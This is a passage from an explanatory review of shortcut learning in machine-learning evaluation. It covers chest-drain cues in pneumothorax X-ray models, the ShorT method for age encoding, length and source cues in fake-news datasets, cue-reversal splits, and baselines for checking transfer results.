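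*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports that an earlier study found drains in over 70% of the pneumothorax cases in one collection. That study's model had a sensitivity (the share of cases it detected) that fell by 13.2% on images without drains. The cue also appears in text. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) lists "tube" and "pigtail" (a type of drain) among the ten words that best predict the pneumothorax label.

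*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) also reports much worse performance on cases without drains. These cases matter most because the patients have not yet received treatment. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the drain. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, so the untreated ones may be harder to see.

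Images with a drain but no pneumothorax help to separate the two explanations, because difficulty in seeing a pneumothorax cannot cause false alarms when there is none. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined a model trained on medical images and text. Among images labelled as having no pneumothorax, the model's estimated probability of pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present. Some of the patients with drains may have had a small pneumothorax that the report left out, which would partly justify the higher probability.

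A more complete design varies both the presence of pneumothorax and the presence of a drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images show a drain and 75% of the other images do not. The test sets contain equal numbers of all four combinations, so a model that only detects drains would score 50%.

This control often needs weak labels itself. One of the two collections in that study, CheXpert, has no drain labels, so the researchers trained a drain detector and kept only the images on which it was confident. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also used a detector, because the available annotations covered only images with pneumothorax. If a detector misses certain kinds of drain, the "no drain" group will contain some of them, and the shortcut will look weaker than it is.

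### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Some cues are harder to classify than a drain. Age affects how likely many diseases are, so a model may have good reason to use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose a method for such cases called ShorT. They count the use of an attribute as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The method keeps the dataset and changes how much information about the attribute the model carries:

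1. The researchers build a network with one output for the disease and another for the patient's age. Both use the same internal representation of the image.
2. They scale the training signal from the age output. A positive scale makes the representation encode age more strongly, a negative scale pushes age information out, and zero gives an ordinary disease model. They train five models at each of 25 settings.
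3. They freeze each representation and train a new predictor to estimate age from it. A small average error means that the model encodes age strongly.
4. They measure unfairness as the change in the model's true-positive and false-positive rates with age.
5. They calculate the rank correlation between the age error and unfairness across the models. A negative correlation means that models that encode age more strongly tend to be less fair, which suggests a shortcut.

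The researchers tested the method on X-rays labelled for effusion, or fluid around the lung. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. They also made a biased version and a balanced version of the data. The biased version dropped mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the age gap to 11.2 years. The balanced version had no age gap.

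| Training data | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) |

The method therefore detected a shortcut that the researchers had deliberately strengthened. The ordinary score would have been misleading, because the average area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, rose from 0.882 on the original data to 0.901 on the biased data.

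Measuring how strongly a model encoded age did not reveal the problem either. Among models that could estimate age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. The presence of information in a model, like the presence of a cue in a dataset, does not show that the model uses it.

In another test, ShorT linked the encoding of race to unfair predictions of an enlarged heart. A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and detected acne very unevenly across ages, but its fairness did not change significantly with the strength of that encoding. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause the unevenness. That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the correlation for acne was −0.18 (*p* = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (*p* = 0.02) that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

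ShorT avoids the usual problem with transfer tests because the topic and label definition stay fixed. It isolates the role of a chosen attribute but not that of the labelling rule, because any faults in the labels remain. For example, if reports mention effusion less reliably for younger patients, the training and test labels share that error, and changing how strongly the model encodes age cannot correct it.

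### Article length in fake news

In misinformation detection, the cue often comes from the sources developers use for each class. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) studied two collections of Urdu news. In the first, Ax-to-Grind, the genuine articles come from news websites and average 35 words, while the fake ones come from fact-checking sites and social media and average 117. Journalists checked the labels, so the length difference comes from how the collection was built rather than from labelling errors. In the second, Notri-Fact, articles in both classes average 160 to 170 words.

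Haroon trained the language model XLM-RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on both:

| Trained on | Accuracy on Ax-to-Grind | Accuracy on Notri-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | 92.9% | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact | 77.3% | 95.3% |

Training on the other collection cost 16 points on Ax-to-Grind but 45 on Notri-Fact. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles fake, as a model that had learned "long means fake" would. (Haroon reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for this run, but always giving the same answer on a balanced set gives about 0.33, so accuracy is the safer figure.)

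The asymmetry and the one-sided errors make length a plausible cause, but the collections also differ in topic and style. For instance, Notri-Fact has more about cricket and entertainment. Haroon tried to measure the effect of length by cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words before training. F1 on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, which suggests that the model did not need the full difference in length to score well. The cut did not remove the length cue, though, because a fake article cut to 50 words is still longer than the average genuine one.

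The 50-word model was not part of the transfer test, where it would have been most useful. A simpler test would be to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and rerun the original model. If length caused the failure, many of the model's answers should change to "genuine".

For English, Haroon used two collections, WELFake and ISOT. WELFake combines four sources, while ISOT's genuine articles all come from Reuters, as do those in the fake-news corpus audited earlier. Whichever collection the model was trained on, it scored at least 0.986 on that collection but was only about 50% accurate on the other. Haroon attributes this partly to the length of WELFake's articles, which average 893 words for fake news and 679 for genuine news. But the model received only the first 256 tokens of each article, so this difference could hardly have affected its results. Publishers' styles are a more likely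 cause, though the experiment did not isolate their effect.

In a third pair of datasets, a sarcasm detector trained on forum posts scored an F1 of 0.642 on tweets. That is 0.146 lower than its score on forum posts, but the better reference point is a model trained on tweets, which scored only 0.046 higher. Most of the drop therefore comes from tweets being a harder test. For a detector trained on tweets and tested on forum posts, the paper describes both a collapse and a technical failure, so that result is not usable.

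### Reversing one cue at a time

A researcher can avoid most differences between datasets by splitting a single one so that the link between a cue and the label is reversed from the training set to the test set. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 misinformation datasets and four cues: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is. In one split, fake items in the training set are mostly negative in tone and genuine ones positive, while the test set has the opposite pattern. As a control, they trained the same model on a random training set of equal size. The table gives some of the results for DeBERTa.

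| Dataset | Cue | Accuracy after random training | Accuracy after training with the reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme (rumours) | Sentiment | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Pheme | Topic | 79.7% | 64.1% |
| Gossipcop (celebrity news) | Sentiment | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| COCO | Style | 50.0% | 100.0% |

The 31.0% score is strong evidence of a shortcut. A model that simply fails to generalise to a new kind of text should score about 50% on a balanced test, while a much lower score suggests that it relies on a cue that now predicts the wrong label. The rises on the last two datasets are harder to explain. Some of the test sets may be very small, since 10 and 12 correct answers out of 21 would give 47.6% and 57.1%.

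These splits show what a model learns when researchers exaggerate a cue, which differs from what it learns from the original data. In Pheme, fake and genuine items had similar distributions of all four features before the researchers divided them, so the cue comes mainly from the split and not from a labelling rule or collection practice.

Wan and colleagues also used a language model to add cues by rewriting the texts, for instance with simple or complex words, and again reversed the link between cue and label in the test data. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. When the rewriting was meant to imitate younger or older authors, its accuracy was still 74.6%. Human judges could hardly tell these imitations apart, so there was probably little difference for the model to learn.

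The change in wording barely affected two language models that judged the texts from instructions alone. They had not been trained on the misleading examples, so they could not have learned the cue from them. But neither was a good detector, with accuracies of only 54% and 59% on the original texts.

### When a good score misleads

A model can also do well on a new dataset because both datasets contain the same artifact. Suppose a second team applies the three rules behind the bridge dataset to hospital records. The topics, wording and people involved would all be different, but the word-counting model would again score 100%.

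Real datasets can share artifacts in the same way. The chest X-ray datasets NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert come from different hospitals, but both hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains could transfer well between them. Commit-based code datasets also share an artifact, because fixes tend to add code, and some of these datasets have functions in common.

A tester can check for this by transferring a simple baseline along with the model, such as one that uses only the claim, the length of the text or the number of shared words. If the baseline also does well on the new dataset, the model's good score is weak evidence that the model has learned the task. This happened with the hypothesis-only classifiers that worked on NLI data from several different language models. If the baseline falls to chance and the model does not, the model must be using something else, which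 could still be a shortcut that the baseline cannot represent.
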